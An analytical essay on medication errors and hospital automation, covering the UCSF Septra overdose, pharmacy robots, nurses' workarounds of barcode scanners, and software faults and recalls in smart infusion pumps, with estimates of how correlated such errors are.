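The 2013 overdose of the teenager in San Francisco involved only one patient, but it got past more safeguards than any of the heparin cases. The fullest account is in *The Digital Doctor* (2015) by Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where the overdose happened. The boy was 16, had a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections, and had come in for a routine colonoscopy. He regularly took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra, and the resident (a doctor in training) who admitted him meant to continue it.

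The boy weighed 38.6 kilograms. The hospital's computer took doses for children under 40 kilograms in milligrams per kilogram, so the resident ordered 5 mg/kg, which came to 193 mg. A tablet contains 160 mg of the ingredient used to calculate the dose, so the pharmacist, following a rounding rule, asked her to re-enter the order as 160 mg. She typed 160, but the dose field was still set to milligrams per kilogram. The computer multiplied 160 by 38.6 and calculated a dose of more than 6,000 mg, or 38½ tablets.

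The computer detected the overdose and alerted the resident, who dismissed the warning. In the chapter *The Doctor*, Wachter describes the alerts as a constant nuisance to her, since even giving Tylenol to a feverish child every four hours set one off. The order then returned to the pharmacist, who saw the 160 he was expecting, dismissed an alert as well, and approved the dose.

After that the order went to the pharmacy robot, which packed 38½ tablets as instructed. A technician counting out 38½ antibiotic tablets for one child would have had a few minutes to wonder about the number, even without knowing anything about the patient. Telecare Aware's *Weekend Must Read* quotes Wachter's introduction, which describes a process that "never could have happened in the age of paper". That is a slight overstatement, because doctors can also write the wrong unit on paper. But in the age of paper,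 someone handling the tablets would very likely have called the doctor.

The packets reached a nurse who had worked at the hospital for ten months. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to her and that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the first packet, and the computer confirmed a dose of 39 pills (the half tablet had its own packet). She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and gave him the tablets. Some hours later he felt numb and tingling all over, then had a seizure. He nearly died but recovered.

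The safeguards failed for different reasons. The robot and the scanner took the dose from the order, so their beta factor for this kind of error was 100% and they added no check on the size of the dose. The two alerts compared the order with normal limits, so they were independent of it, and both worked. The doctor and the pharmacist both ignored them because the same system had shown them too many pointless alerts before.

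The nurse also had independent evidence, a cup half full of tablets, and at first she drew the right conclusion from it. The scan then weakened her doubt. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own doubts. If the scanner had been out of order that evening, she might have called someone, so a check with no information of its own can be worse than no check.

### What 100% accuracy measures

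By the measure used in the studies above, UCSF's robot made no error that night. A dispensing error is a difference between what the order specifies and what the pharmacy supplies, so all 39 packets would have counted as correct. Beard and Smith point out that in a linked system the doctor who prescribes a drug also writes its label, so the label always matches the request. This prevents copying errors, but it also means that a wrong request gets a matching label.

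A perfect robot therefore eliminates picking errors but doesn't change how many bad orders reach patients, unless installing it also removes people who used to catch them. The English hospital stopped making two dispensing checks after it linked its robots to the prescribing computer. It reasoned that the robot acted only after a pharmacist had approved the prescription and that nobody could interfere with the electronic link. Most of the dispensing then passed from technicians to less qualified assistants. This was justified for picking errors, and the hospital sent the technicians to the wards, where they may well have done more good. But fewer trained people now read each prescription after the pharmacist.

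We can use the worked example to estimate roughly how many errors might get through because human pickers are no longer there to notice bad orders. If the hospital's doctors write 10,000 mistaken orders a year and the pharmacist misses 1% of them, 100 reach the picking stage. The robot prevents 130 picking errors a year, so the hospital would have fewer errors with it even if human pickers would have noticed all 100 bad orders, which is unrealistic.

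The number of errors caught understates the value of pickers' checks, though. A technician without the patient's chart can't tell whether 20 mg should have been 10 mg, but can tell that 38½ tablets is absurd. The bad orders that pickers can catch are therefore likely to include the most dangerous ones. A robot could make up for the loss of the pickers' check by refusing any quantity far above the usual, which requires no knowledge of the patient.

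### How far the cases count against the studies

The real clusters were much smaller than the 5,000 wrong doses in the worked example, affecting three infants in Los Angeles, six in Indianapolis and roughly 14 to 17 in Corpus Christi. A fault the size of the Indianapolis one would have to occur about 22 times a year to cancel the 130 errors that the robot prevents each year. But half of the Indianapolis infants died, whereas none of the 3,703 errors in the Taiwanese study harmed anyone, so one such cluster can do more harm than many years of ordinary errors.

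Ordinary slips can kill too. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Let's Stop the Bleeding* (2006) describes an intensive care nurse who took heparin from a cabinet instead of Hespan, a fluid for patients who have lost blood. Both names appeared on the cabinet's screen. She gave two bags to a woman who was already bleeding, and the woman died. Nobody else received the wrong drug, so the case never became national news as the infants' deaths did. Famous cases therefore make clustered errors look more typical of hospital deaths than they are.

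The studies have the opposite bias. If a serious shared fault occurred once in 50 years, as in the worked example, the three months in Kobe would have had about a 0.5% chance of including one, and the seven years in Taiwan only about 13%. None of the before-and-after comparisons reports how many of its errors had a common cause. They show that dispensing errors become less frequent, but can't show whether the remaining ones become more correlated over the long run.

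The Pennsylvania advisory gives some indication of what usually happens to filling errors. It describes six cases in which someone stocked one or two cabinets or drawers with the wrong drug or strength. In three of them, a nurse or colleague found the wrong vials before any patient received them, including magnesium sulphate among the heparin in two separate cabinets. In each of the other three, the error reached one patient, as far as the reports show. The cases were chosen as illustrations, so their proportions cannot be used to estimate a rate. A hospital could soon estimate one by recording every filling error and the number of patients it reached.

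## What do bedside barcode checks catch, and why do nurses work around them?

A barcode scan would probably have prevented the Indianapolis deaths, because the labels on the strong heparin vials were accurate. To give the wrong dose, five nurses would have had to dismiss an alert, which is harder than failing to read a label they thought they knew. Scanning should therefore limit the harm from a wrongly filled drawer as well as catch individual nurses' mix-ups.

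### What the computer compares

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, describe the usual sequence. The nurse scans her own badge, collects the drugs and checks their labels against the patient's medication list on a screen. She then scans each drug and the patient's wristband, gives the drugs, and records that she has given them. The computer uses the wristband to find the patient's orders and checks whether the scanned product and strength match them. If they do not, an alert appears. The nurse can correct the mistake, or override the alert by entering a reason and going ahead. She can also override when a barcode will not scan.

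The computer doesn't check whether the order is correct or whether the tablet matches its label, so a wrong order passes, as it did in San Francisco, and so does a wrong drug under the right label. It also can't detect what happens after the scan. If an order calls for 4 mg of morphine and the pharmacy supplies a 10 mg syringe, the nurse herself has to stop at 4 mg. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017), the protocol for a Dutch study, excluded all mistakes in preparing drugs because scanning cannot prevent them.

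### How many errors scanning prevents

The best evidence of benefit comes from *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon, Keohane and colleagues, New England Journal of Medicine, 2010). Observers watched staff give 14,041 doses at an American teaching hospital that was introducing scanners. Excluding doses given early or late, the error rate was 11.5% on units without scanners and 6.8% on units with them, a reduction of 41%. Two clinicians judged which errors could have harmed the patient, and the rate of those fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Timing errors fell by 27%, but potentially harmful timing errors did not change significantly.

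The hospital introduced an electronic medication record along with the scanners. Before the change, 6.1% of the orders the researchers reviewed contained a transcription error, and afterwards none did. That improvement probably came from the record, since staff no longer had to copy orders by hand.

An error rate of 6.8% still means an error in about one dose in fifteen. That is far higher than the rates in the pharmacy studies, partly because observers notice mistakes that nobody reports. Bedside scanning makes errors less frequent but not rare, a weaker result than the robots achieved.

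Reviews of the wider research have become more favourable. Young, Slebodnik and Sands (2010), in *Bar code technology and medication administration error*, concluded that scanning did not clearly reduce errors, though it helped hospitals identify errors that standard methods miss. Hutton, Ding and Wellman (2021), in *The effects of bar-coding technology on medication errors*, found that errors fell in every study they included. Most of the evidence is American, however. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, the plan for an evaluation at three British hospital trusts, also notes that researchers know little about how scanning produces its benefit.

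Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning on medication administration*, observed six wards in Rotterdam before and after the hospital introduced both barcode scanning and a robot that packs single doses. The share of doses with an error fell from 19.5% to 15.8%, and potentially harmful errors fell much further, from 44 in 1,490 doses to 5 in 1,630. But nurses scanned only 56% of the drugs and 14% of the wristbands, so much of the improvement may have come from the robot or from other changes between 2018 and 2020.

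### Fifteen ways around the scanner

Koppel and his colleagues studied how nurses used barcode scanners at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, attended committee meetings, and analysed a month of computer logs from four hospitals, covering 307,698 drug administrations. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 causes, including dead batteries, chewed wristbands, sleeping patients, and carts too wide for the door.

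Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the drugs they gave and 4.2% of the patients they identified. The study counted any dose recorded without a confirming scan as an override, whatever the reason, so the 10.3% is not the share of warnings that nurses ignored. In about three-quarters of the drug overrides (24,620 of 31,772), the stated reason was that the barcode would not scan, and in another 5,062 the barcode was missing or damaged.

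The system also caught real mistakes. Over a later year, 23,828 alerts at the same four hospitals apparently led staff to change the drug or the patient. That is about 2,000 a month, compared with nearly 38,000 overrides in the month covered by the logs. A nurse who got an alert or a failed scan therefore had good reason to expect a nuisance rather than a real mistake.

Some workarounds leave no override in the log because the computer receives a valid scan. Koppel and his colleagues found copies of patients' wristband barcodes on carts, doorjambs, clipboards, supply cupboards and the scanners themselves. Some nurses wore a set of them on a sleeve. Scanning a copy saved time when a cart would not fit into a room, and avoided disturbing patients who were sleeping or in isolation.

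When a nurse scans a copy of a patient's barcode instead of the wristband, the computer can still check that the drug was ordered for that patient. If she picks up Mr Smith's tablets and scans Mrs Jones's code, an alert appears. But if she scans the copy of Mr Smith's code on the doorjamb and then gives his tablets to the man in the next bed, no alert appears, because she hasn't scanned the wristband that would show he is the wrong patient.

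In the protocol for the Dutch study, van der Veen and colleagues mention hospitals that officially attach short-stay surgical patients' wristbands to the medication cart instead of to the patients. A nurse who scans a wristband on the cart there is following procedure, so a researcher counting departures from procedure would not count this scan.

Another workaround is to scan one packet several times. Suppose a patient needs 200 mg and the nurse has four packets that she believes are 50 mg each. Scanning one packet four times is quicker than handling all four, and the computer adds up the right total. But the other three packets go unchecked, and one may hold a different strength or a different tablet that looks the same. Nurses also do this when the pharmacy sends half a dose. They scan the packet twice, record a full dose, and have to remember to give the rest later.

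The four hospitals in the Dutch protocol handled multiple tablets in different ways. One required the nurse to scan every unit, and another had the nurse scan once and then showed a message asking for the rest. At the other two, the nurse scanned one unit and adjusted the number by hand, so the standard procedure left the other packets unchecked.

The third practice is to skip reading the label and take the absence of an alarm as proof that the dose is correct. The hospitals Koppel studied required nurses to compare the label with the screen before scanning, but some scanned straight from the drawer. A nurse may hear no alarm because the drug matches, but also because a colleague has muted the sound to avoid waking patients, the nurse has left the cart and its screen in the hallway, or the ward is too noisy. Some scanners beep for almost everything, so nurses may confuse the sound of a wrong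 scan with that of a correct one.

A nurse who looks at a dose can catch mistakes that a scan cannot, such as a mislabelled packet. If nurses look only when an alarm sounds, the hospital has one check where it believes it has two. Some hospitals drop a human check deliberately. Pharmacists in *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, a recent focus-group study at a children's hospital, saw it as an advantage that scanning could replace a colleague's manual double-check. That may well be worthwhile, given how poorly people double-check one another, but only if staff do scan.

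### Do workarounds go with more errors?

Koppel's team listed the errors each workaround could cause but did not count how many resulted. The Dutch researchers set out to measure the connection between workarounds and errors at four of the eight hospitals in the Netherlands that used barcode scanning when they planned the study. Between 2014 and 2016, trained pharmacy students accompanied 272 nurses on their rounds. The nurses knew they were being observed, but not what the students were recording. After each round, the students compared their notes with the prescriptions to find errors and with the ward's procedures to find workarounds.

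Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018), in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, report that workarounds occurred in about two-thirds of 5,793 administrations. The odds of an error were 3.06 times as high when there was a workaround (95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). For example, if 5% of doses given without a workaround contained an error, this ratio would imply errors in about 14% of doses given with one. The most common workaround was not scanning anything, which made up 36% of the total.

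It is less certain that the workarounds caused the errors. Omitted doses made up 78% of the errors, and a scan cannot reveal a dose that the nurse never picked up, although the list of due drugs on the screen might. Rushed nurses probably both skip scans and forget doses. In a further analysis of the same data, van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, found that the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on shifts with six or more patients per nurse as on shifts with five or fewer. The protocol lists the ward, the day and the time of the round among the factors to adjust for when comparing errors, but not the number of patients per nurse. Part of the threefold difference may therefore reflect workload.

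The same analysis found no significant link between workarounds and a nurse's experience. That fits Koppel's view that most workarounds are responses to equipment and procedures that do not suit the work, and that telling nurses to follow the rules will do little to prevent them.

In *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice* (2021), Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues watched 44 nurses give 884 drugs to 213 patients on two Norwegian wards. The nurses scanned 71% of the drugs. Of the 259 they did not scan, 196 had no barcode, largely because nurses on those wards packed and labelled many doses themselves. Some saved old labels to avoid printing new ones, which makes it easier to put a correct label on the wrong drug. Scanning still kept 11 patients, about 5% of those observed, from getting a wrongly dispensed drug. One mix-up the researchers describe was Lescol, a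 cholesterol drug, in place of Losec, which reduces stomach acid.

These rates probably make practice look better than it usually is, since some of the Norwegian nurses indicated that they were scanning because someone was watching. Computer records avoid that problem. *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* (2025) uses them to examine 613,868 administrations on five wards of a London hospital trust over the 16 months after it introduced scanning in 2019.

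| Where | Drugs scanned | Patients scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Mulac and colleagues, two Norwegian wards | 71% | 80% |
| Jessurun and colleagues, six Rotterdam wards | 56% | 14% |
| London, best of the five wards | 67% | 89% |
| London, busiest of the five wards | 6% | 5% |

Scanning declined on four of the five London wards. On the busiest, an acute medical unit that gave about 500 doses a day, it fell from around 25% to around 5%. On the fifth ward, a senior nurse ran a competition under the slogan "we scan because we can", and drug scanning rose from under 20% to over 55%.

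The London researchers also examined a month of alerts from four of the wards, omitting the busiest because its nurses scanned so little. Staff changed what they were doing after 216 of 586 alerts, or 37%. They did so after 82% of the alerts for a wrong patient's wristband, but only 27% of those for an expired or discontinued order. Some of the alerts they overrode were false alarms, such as a warning when a nurse used two 2.5 mg tablets for a 5 mg dose. Nurses seem to have been fairly good at telling which kinds of alert mattered, which is more encouraging than the overall 37%.

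### When one cause disables the check for a whole ward

Most of this evidence does not fit the claim that automation leaves errors rare and correlated. Errors remained common after the scanners arrived, and nurses skipped scans for varied reasons, including torn labels, sleeping patients and syringes of the wrong size. If one nurse forgets a tablet and another on a different ward scans a packet twice, the two errors are unrelated. Such independent errors persisted because nurses used the scanners only some of the time.

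A heavy workload can lead many nurses to skip scans, but it affects the check more than the errors themselves. Suppose a ward giving 500 doses a day stops scanning altogether, and its error rate returns from the 6.8% that Poon's team measured with the system to the 11.5% they found on units without it. Errors would rise from 34 a day to about 58. The extra 24 would be harmful, but they would be different mistakes with different patients, unlike a single fault repeated in every packet. The ward might do somewhat worse if its nurses had lost the habit of reading labels.

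Some faults can disable scanning across a whole ward at once. Koppel's team found drug barcodes hidden under a second label, which the hospital had added to remind nurses to scan. After some batteries failed, one hospital system charged all of them continually, which wore them out faster, until it had to replace the batteries in every machine at every hospital. On the children's wards in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, liquid medicines made labels illegible, and new patients could not get a usable wristband when the printer failed. Most of these shared faults are easy to notice, because the nurse knows the scanner isn't working and the log fills with overrides.

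The reasons recorded in the log can also be wrong. On four of the London wards, nurses most often gave "barcode unreadable" as their reason for not scanning a drug, and this was the first option on the menu. A manager who believed it might order better labels when the nurses were really short of time.

The claim fits much better when the check has stopped working but the record still shows a completed scan. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better?* (2021) describes the first nurse its writers watched after installing a barcode system. The label on the drug was smudged, so she copied the label from the ordering system and pasted it in. The computer was then comparing the order with itself, the same problem Wiener found with the moving map, so any drug in her hand would have passed. If the pharmacy had sent out a batch with smudged labels, every nurse on the ward would have had the same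 reason to do this.

In the model of a wrongly filled drawer, nurses who trust the drawer as those in Indianapolis did give nine wrong doses on average. If each nurse also has a 71% chance of scanning the vial, as in Norway, and always heeds the alert, the average falls to about one wrong dose for every three such drawers. At the 6% scanning rate of London's busiest ward, it is still between five and six per drawer. Scanning can therefore make errors less correlated across patients, the opposite of what the claim predicts.

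This calculation assumes that each nurse decides separately whether to scan. If the vials' barcodes are unreadable and all the nurses paste in the code from the order, the average goes back to nine, and the log contains nine matching scans. None of these studies reports this happening to a group of patients, but an override log would not reveal it. To detect it, a hospital would have to compare the drugs left in the drawer with the doses on record, or send someone to watch a medication round.

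## What happens when the fault is in an infusion pump's software?

An infusion pump keeps delivering medicine for hours after the nurse has left the room, so a fault in its software can harm a patient while nobody is watching, whereas a nurse whose scanner fails still has the drug in her hand and can read the label. Every pump running the same version of the software has the same fault.

### How a nurse programs a smart pump

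Before the 1970s, nurses gave infusions by gravity and adjusted the drip by hand. The pumps that followed, according to *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, accepted only a rate in millilitres per hour, so somebody had to convert the prescribed dose into a rate. Smart pumps, which Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat (2023) date to 1996 in *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*, can do the conversion themselves. The nurse chooses the type of ward, the drug and its concentration from menus, then enters the dose and, for many drugs, the patient's weight. For a drug dosed by weight, the pump calculates

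rate (mL/h) = dose (µg/kg/min) × weight (kg) × 60 ÷ concentration (µg/mL)

A 70 kg patient who needs 5 µg/kg/min from a bag containing 2,000 µg/mL should therefore get 10.5 mL an hour.

The pump also compares the dose with the limits in its drug library, which the hospital's pharmacists set. A dose beyond a soft limit raises an alert, which the nurse can override. A hard limit blocks the infusion until she changes the dose. If the hard limit for this drug is 20 µg/kg/min and the nurse types 50 instead of 5, the pump will not start. If she types 6, it will, because 6 is reasonable for some patients. The library catches large slips and misses small ones, the opposite of what Wiener's rule predicts for digital devices.

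Nurses can also run most smart pumps in a basic mode with no limits. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports that nurses used the drug library for 87% of infusions between 2014 and 2016. About 4% of infusions raised an alert. Nurses overrode 74% of the alerts, cancelled the programming after 23%, and entered a new setting after 3%.

### Do smart pumps prevent errors?

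*Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* (Lyons, Furniss and colleagues, 2018) is the best comparison of smart and ordinary pumps. At 16 English hospital trusts, trained observers, usually a nurse and a pharmacist who worked there, compared 2,008 running infusions with the patients' orders and the hospital's rules. They found errors in 10.3% of infusions on smart pumps and 10.8% of those on other pumps, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

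One reason is that the drug libraries were incomplete. A third of the 640 smart-pump infusions were of drugs with no suitable entry, and nurses bypassed some of the entries that existed, so the libraries checked only 356 infusions, or 56%. The libraries also couldn't have caught many of the errors. The two most common kinds were rates that differed from the order and infusions that nobody had ordered, and a pump that compares a dose with general limits can't detect either unless the rate is extreme.

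The method also put smart pumps at a disadvantage. The observers saw only infusions that were already running, so they missed any tenfold error that a hard limit had blocked. Lyons and her colleagues acknowledge that smart pumps may prevent rare, severe errors that their short visits did not reveal. Only 23 infusions (1.1%) had an error that could have harmed the patient, too few to show whether smart pumps prevent such errors.

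Gravity infusions had errors much more often than infusions given by either kind of pump. Errors occurred in 21.5% of them, and they accounted for eight of the twelve most serious rate errors although they made up only 8% of infusions. Replacing gravity infusions with any pump would probably have prevented more errors than replacing ordinary pumps with smart ones.

Other studies are more favourable. The review *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* cites one that found an 80% reduction in infusion errors and another in which smart pumps stopped 1,136 errors in an adult intensive care unit over two years, 74 of them among the most dangerous. But a count of intercepted errors does not show how many the nurses would have noticed themselves. Giuliano and colleagues conclude that smart pumps have not measurably reduced harm from drugs when nurses program them by hand. The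 evidence that automation reduces errors is therefore weaker for smart pumps than for pharmacy robots.

### 56,000 reports and no rate

In April 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, announced a campaign to make infusion pumps safer. The FDA's *White Paper* (2010) explains why. From 2005 through 2009 the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving pumps, including many injuries and deaths, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Fourteen were Class I, meaning the device had a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Another 70 were Class II, meaning the device could cause temporary or reversible harm, or had a remote chance of causing serious harm. A recall does not always remove a device from the hospital, and for software it often means installing a corrected version.

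The FDA concluded that many of the problems came from poor design and engineering. One pump had a defect called "key bounce", which occasionally made it register a single keystroke as several. A nurse who typed 10 mL an hour could get 100, and anyone who looked at the setting afterwards would probably blame her typing. Other pumps stayed silent when an alarm should have sounded, or sounded alarms for no reason. Some screens did not make clear whether to enter the patient's weight in pounds or kilograms, and mixing them up changes the dose by a factor of 2.2.

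These figures do not give an error rate, because nobody counted the infusions. The white paper cites an estimate that American hospitals and other healthcare settings had over two million pumps in 2006. If each pump ran one infusion a day (an invented figure), there would have been about 3.65 billion infusions in five years, or one report for every 65,000. If hospitals reported only one event in a hundred, the true rate would be one event in every 650 infusions. The 56,000 reports also include mistakes by users, so the share due to software is unknown.

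Even one in 650, or 0.15%, is well below the 1.1% of infusions in which Lyons's observers found a potentially harmful error. Pump faults may be less common than ordinary mistakes, or the gap may exist only because observers record errors that might have done harm, while hospitals mostly report events that alarmed somebody.

### What sets off a defect

The software in a modern pump can exceed 100,000 lines of code. In an account of its research on pump software, the FDA says that comprehensively testing a whole system is beyond the state of the art for all but the simplest systems. Some defects therefore go undetected until an unusual sequence of events exposes them.

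The largest recent case began in February 2020, when the manufacturer BD recalled its Alaris pumps. MedTech Dive reported 774,000 affected devices in the United States, 55 injuries and one death. BD claimed that Alaris was involved in the care of 70% of patients receiving infusions. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall BD Alaris System with Guardrails Suite MX* (2020) puts the worldwide total at 870,070 and lists five problems:

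- A system error could stop nurses from changing the settings.
- A pump with a delayed start might not supply the trickle of fluid that keeps a vein open.
- The low-battery alarm could fail, so that the infusion stopped without warning.
- The alarm at the end of an infusion had too low a priority, so staff could miss it.
- Nurses could make mistakes when entering a concentration that was not on the menu.

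The last two did not require a malfunction, because the pump worked as designed and the design made human errors more likely. BD offered corrected software in July 2021, 17 months after the recall began. According to ONS Voice's *BD Issues Class I Recall of Alaris System Infusion Pumps*, the company had distributed the oldest affected units in July 2004.

Baxter's Spectrum pumps had a defect in the alarm for blockages between the bag and the pump. According to the FDA's *Baxter Healthcare Recalls SIGMA Spectrum Infusion Pumps with Master Drug Library*, once a nurse had acknowledged the first alarm, the pump changed how it detected blockages for the rest of that infusion. If the nurse restarted the pump without fully clearing the blockage, it might not sound the alarm again. It could then appear to be infusing normally while delivering too little of the drug or none. The recall covered more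 than 277,000 US devices, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA upgrades Baxter infusion pump safety issue to Class I recall*. OR Manager reports that Baxter had received reports of 51 serious injuries and three deaths over five years that might be linked to the fault. The link is hard to establish because a patient who needs a constant infusion of a heart drug is already in danger, and a pump that seems to be working leaves little evidence.

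Baxter's attempt to correct this introduced false blockage alarms, which interrupted treatment and wore out the staff who had to answer them. In June 2023 the company recalled 22,769 pumps after 131 complaints and three serious injuries, according to the FDA's *Baxter Healthcare Corporation Recalls SIGMA Spectrum Infusion Pumps with Master Drug Library*. The remedy was to reinstall the old software, so nurses had to follow the earlier instructions for pumps that might miss a blockage.

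The Ivenix pump, made by Fresenius Kabi, has gone through a similar cycle. In January 2025, Healthcare Purchasing News' *Fresenius Kabi Issues Letter About High-Risk Issue With Infusion System Software* described a fault that made the pump stop working if someone pressed its Pause Audio button 70 or more times during an alarm. Another fault in the same versions, listed in Consumer Recalls USA's *Fresenius Kabi USA, LLC recalls Ivenix Infusion System (IIS), LVP Software LVP-SW-0005*, occurred only if a nurse started a second infusion at the exact moment the first one finished.

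In November 2025 Fresenius Kabi warned customers of two more faults, which it had linked to two serious injuries. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* for these pumps says that the screen froze if a nurse typed a rate above the library's limit with two leading zeros, such as 0010, and then pressed "Back" or "OK". Pumps that had spent a long time on battery power could also misreport their remaining charge and shut down without the usual warnings. Version 5.10.2 corrected both faults but introduced a new one, in which the pump could misreport its battery's health, typically as 69%, and set off an alarm that shuts the pump down within five minutes unless somebody plugs it in. In April 2026 the company told hospitals to keep the pumps plugged in at all times, according to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction*, and had received no reports of serious injuries from the new fault by then.

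ICU Medical's Plum Duo pump had two faults in 2025. In April, RecallCheck's *ICU Medical Plum Duo* recorded that one way of programming the pump could bypass the alert for a dose above the maximum. ICU Medical found this fault, which affected 1,701 pumps, in its own tests. In July, the company told hospitals to quarantine affected pumps because two sequences of programming steps and alarms could make the screen unresponsive. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* for the Plum Duo reports no injuries. The first fault is more worrying, even though the FDA put it in a lower class, because a missing alert is hard to notice.

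Shared faults can also arise outside the software. *FDA Updates BD Alaris Infusion Set Recall, Warns of Worse Pump Performance* (October 2026) concerns the tubing that carries the drug from the bag through the pump. BD found that parts such as filters and valves made its pumps less accurate than it had previously disclosed, mostly at rates below 1 mL an hour. Staff may not recognise the pump as the cause when a patient's condition changes. BD had reported no serious injuries or deaths by August 2026.

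Sound software can also be installed on the wrong pump. In June 2025 Baxter warned that some of its older V6 pumps might have software meant for the newer V8, and vice versa. Each version is designed for a different pumping mechanism, so the wrong one can make the flow too fast or too slow. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Recall* lists only 42 serial numbers, so this mix-up was more like an ordinary human slip than a fault in every copy of the software.

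### Faults in the drug library

Pharmacists edit the library on a computer, and the hospital's network sends it to the pumps. The harm a wrong entry does depends on the kind of entry.

If the upper limit for a drug is set ten times too high, most patients are unharmed because nurses still type the right dose. An overdose also requires a large typing error that the correct limit would have blocked. If nurses give the drug 5,000 times a year and type ten times the dose once in 10,000 infusions, the wrong limit would let through an average of one overdose every two years. The fault is on every pump, but the overdoses it lets through come from independent errors.

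A wrong concentration is much more dangerous because the pump uses it to calculate the rate. In the earlier example, if the library lists the bag as 1,000 µg/mL when it contains 2,000, the pump will run at 21 mL an hour. Every patient on the drug will get twice the intended dose, while the screen shows the correct dose. No second mistake is necessary, and the overdoses would continue on every ward until somebody checked the bag against the menu or wondered why so many patients were reacting badly.

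The program hospitals use to write a pump's drug library can also be faulty. In 2021 Baxter recalled Dose IQ, its program for Spectrum IQ pumps. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Dose IQ Safety Software* (2021) describes a mismatch between the drug identifiers on the program's screen and those in the file on the pump. A pharmacist could find the library correct on the computer while the pump's copy was different. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Class I Recall* (2021) reported 15 complaints and no injuries.

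In November 2025 ICU Medical warned that, after some hospitals upgraded its library software, the summary of changes that pharmacists use to review a new drug library no longer worked properly. Pharmacists had to check the changes another way, and the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall LifeShield Infusion Safety Software Suite* (2025) warns that skipping this check could lead to overdoses or underdoses. The recall covered only seven customers.

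Even a correct library does not reach all the pumps at once. Giuliano and colleagues describe Parkview Health, an American system of 11 hospitals that uses one library for about 3,500 Plum 360 pumps and several hundred others. Typically 75% of the pumps have a new library within 72 hours. The rest may be in storage, in ambulances or at another site, so about 875 of the Plum pumps could still have the old limits after three days. Patients on those pumps remain at risk if the update corrects a dangerous entry, but the delay protects them if the update introduces one. Parkview tests each new library on a separate training system before sending it out.

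### When the electronic record programs the pump

Some hospitals have connected their pumps to the electronic record so that nurses no longer type most of the settings. The nurse scans a barcode, and the record sends the pharmacist-approved order to the correct pump channel. The drug, dose and rate then appear on the screen for the nurse to check and accept. Giuliano and colleagues report about 86% fewer keystrokes.

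At Parkview, manual overrides fell from 2.6% to 0.36% after the hospitals connected the pumps, and edits to programmed settings fell from 1.27 to 0.18 per 100. The hospitals also trained nurses and monitored them more closely during the same period, so the connection may not explain all of the improvement. In *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues (2026) found five studies of such connections. All five reported benefits, but each compared a hospital before and after the change without a control group, and the reviewers judged them all to be at serious risk of bias.

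Neither measure at Parkview would reveal a wrong order. If a doctor orders twice the right dose and it is still within the library's limits, the pump receives the setting without an alert and the record shows a perfect match. A nurse who types a dose has to read it and may wonder about it. When the pump is programmed automatically, an American medicines manager in *Optimising ePrescribing in hospitals through the interoperability of systems and processes* describes her remaining task as "click and say, yes, I accept, I accept". If staff heed its alerts, the library still provides a separate check on extreme doses, which the scanner did not do for the teenager in San Francisco.

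Nurses who depart from an order can also be wrong. In one of Lyons's cases, doctors had prescribed an antibiotic over three hours because the patient's kidneys were not clearing drugs properly. The nurses assumed this was a mistake and gave the dose in three to five minutes, as they usually did. A pump that took its settings from the order would have run for three hours. Automatic programming prevents both good and bad corrections by nurses, and nobody has measured which are more common.

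The connection between the record and the pump can also fail. In February 2025 BD warned that requests from the record could pile up and reach the pump late. The pump might then show settings from an outdated order, and a nurse who accepted them would change a correct infusion to a wrong one. An old order is hard to spot because it is for the right patient and drug, and the dose was correct earlier that day. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* for this fault reports no injuries.

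Parkview had a failure that was much easier to notice. After upgrades to its pharmacy system and electronic record, the rate stopped appearing on the pumps. At first, the staff responsible dismissed the suggestion that the upgrades were to blame. They soon found a fix after the pump logs showed over 900 failures in two weeks, compared with 80 to 90 in the previous two months. The shared fault affected many patients within days, but the blank field was obvious and nurses could type in the rate as they had before.

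### Present in every pump, harmful in a few

Software defects in infusion pumps are a difficult case for the claim that automation makes errors rare and correlated, because every pump of a model may share a defect that affects only one patient at a time.

| Fault | Trigger | Likely pattern of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Baxter's missed alarm | A nurse restarts the pump before fully clearing a blockage | One patient at a time |
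| Ivenix's frozen screen | A rate above the limit with two leading zeros | One patient at a time |
| Ivenix's false battery value | Running on battery power | One at a time, or many in a power cut |
| BD's outdated orders | A backlog of requests | Possibly several patients at once |
| Wrong concentration in a library (invented example) | Any use of the drug | Every patient on the drug |

Each of the first two faults is a common cause of many errors but does not make them cluster in time. Suppose Baxter's defect caused all 54 reported injuries and deaths, or about 11 a year among 277,000 pumps. A hospital with 320 of these pumps, roughly the number of Plum pumps per hospital at Parkview, would see one case every 80 years on average. If nurses' failures to clear blockages are independent, the national total would vary from year to year by about three cases, just as it would for ordinary independent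 errors.

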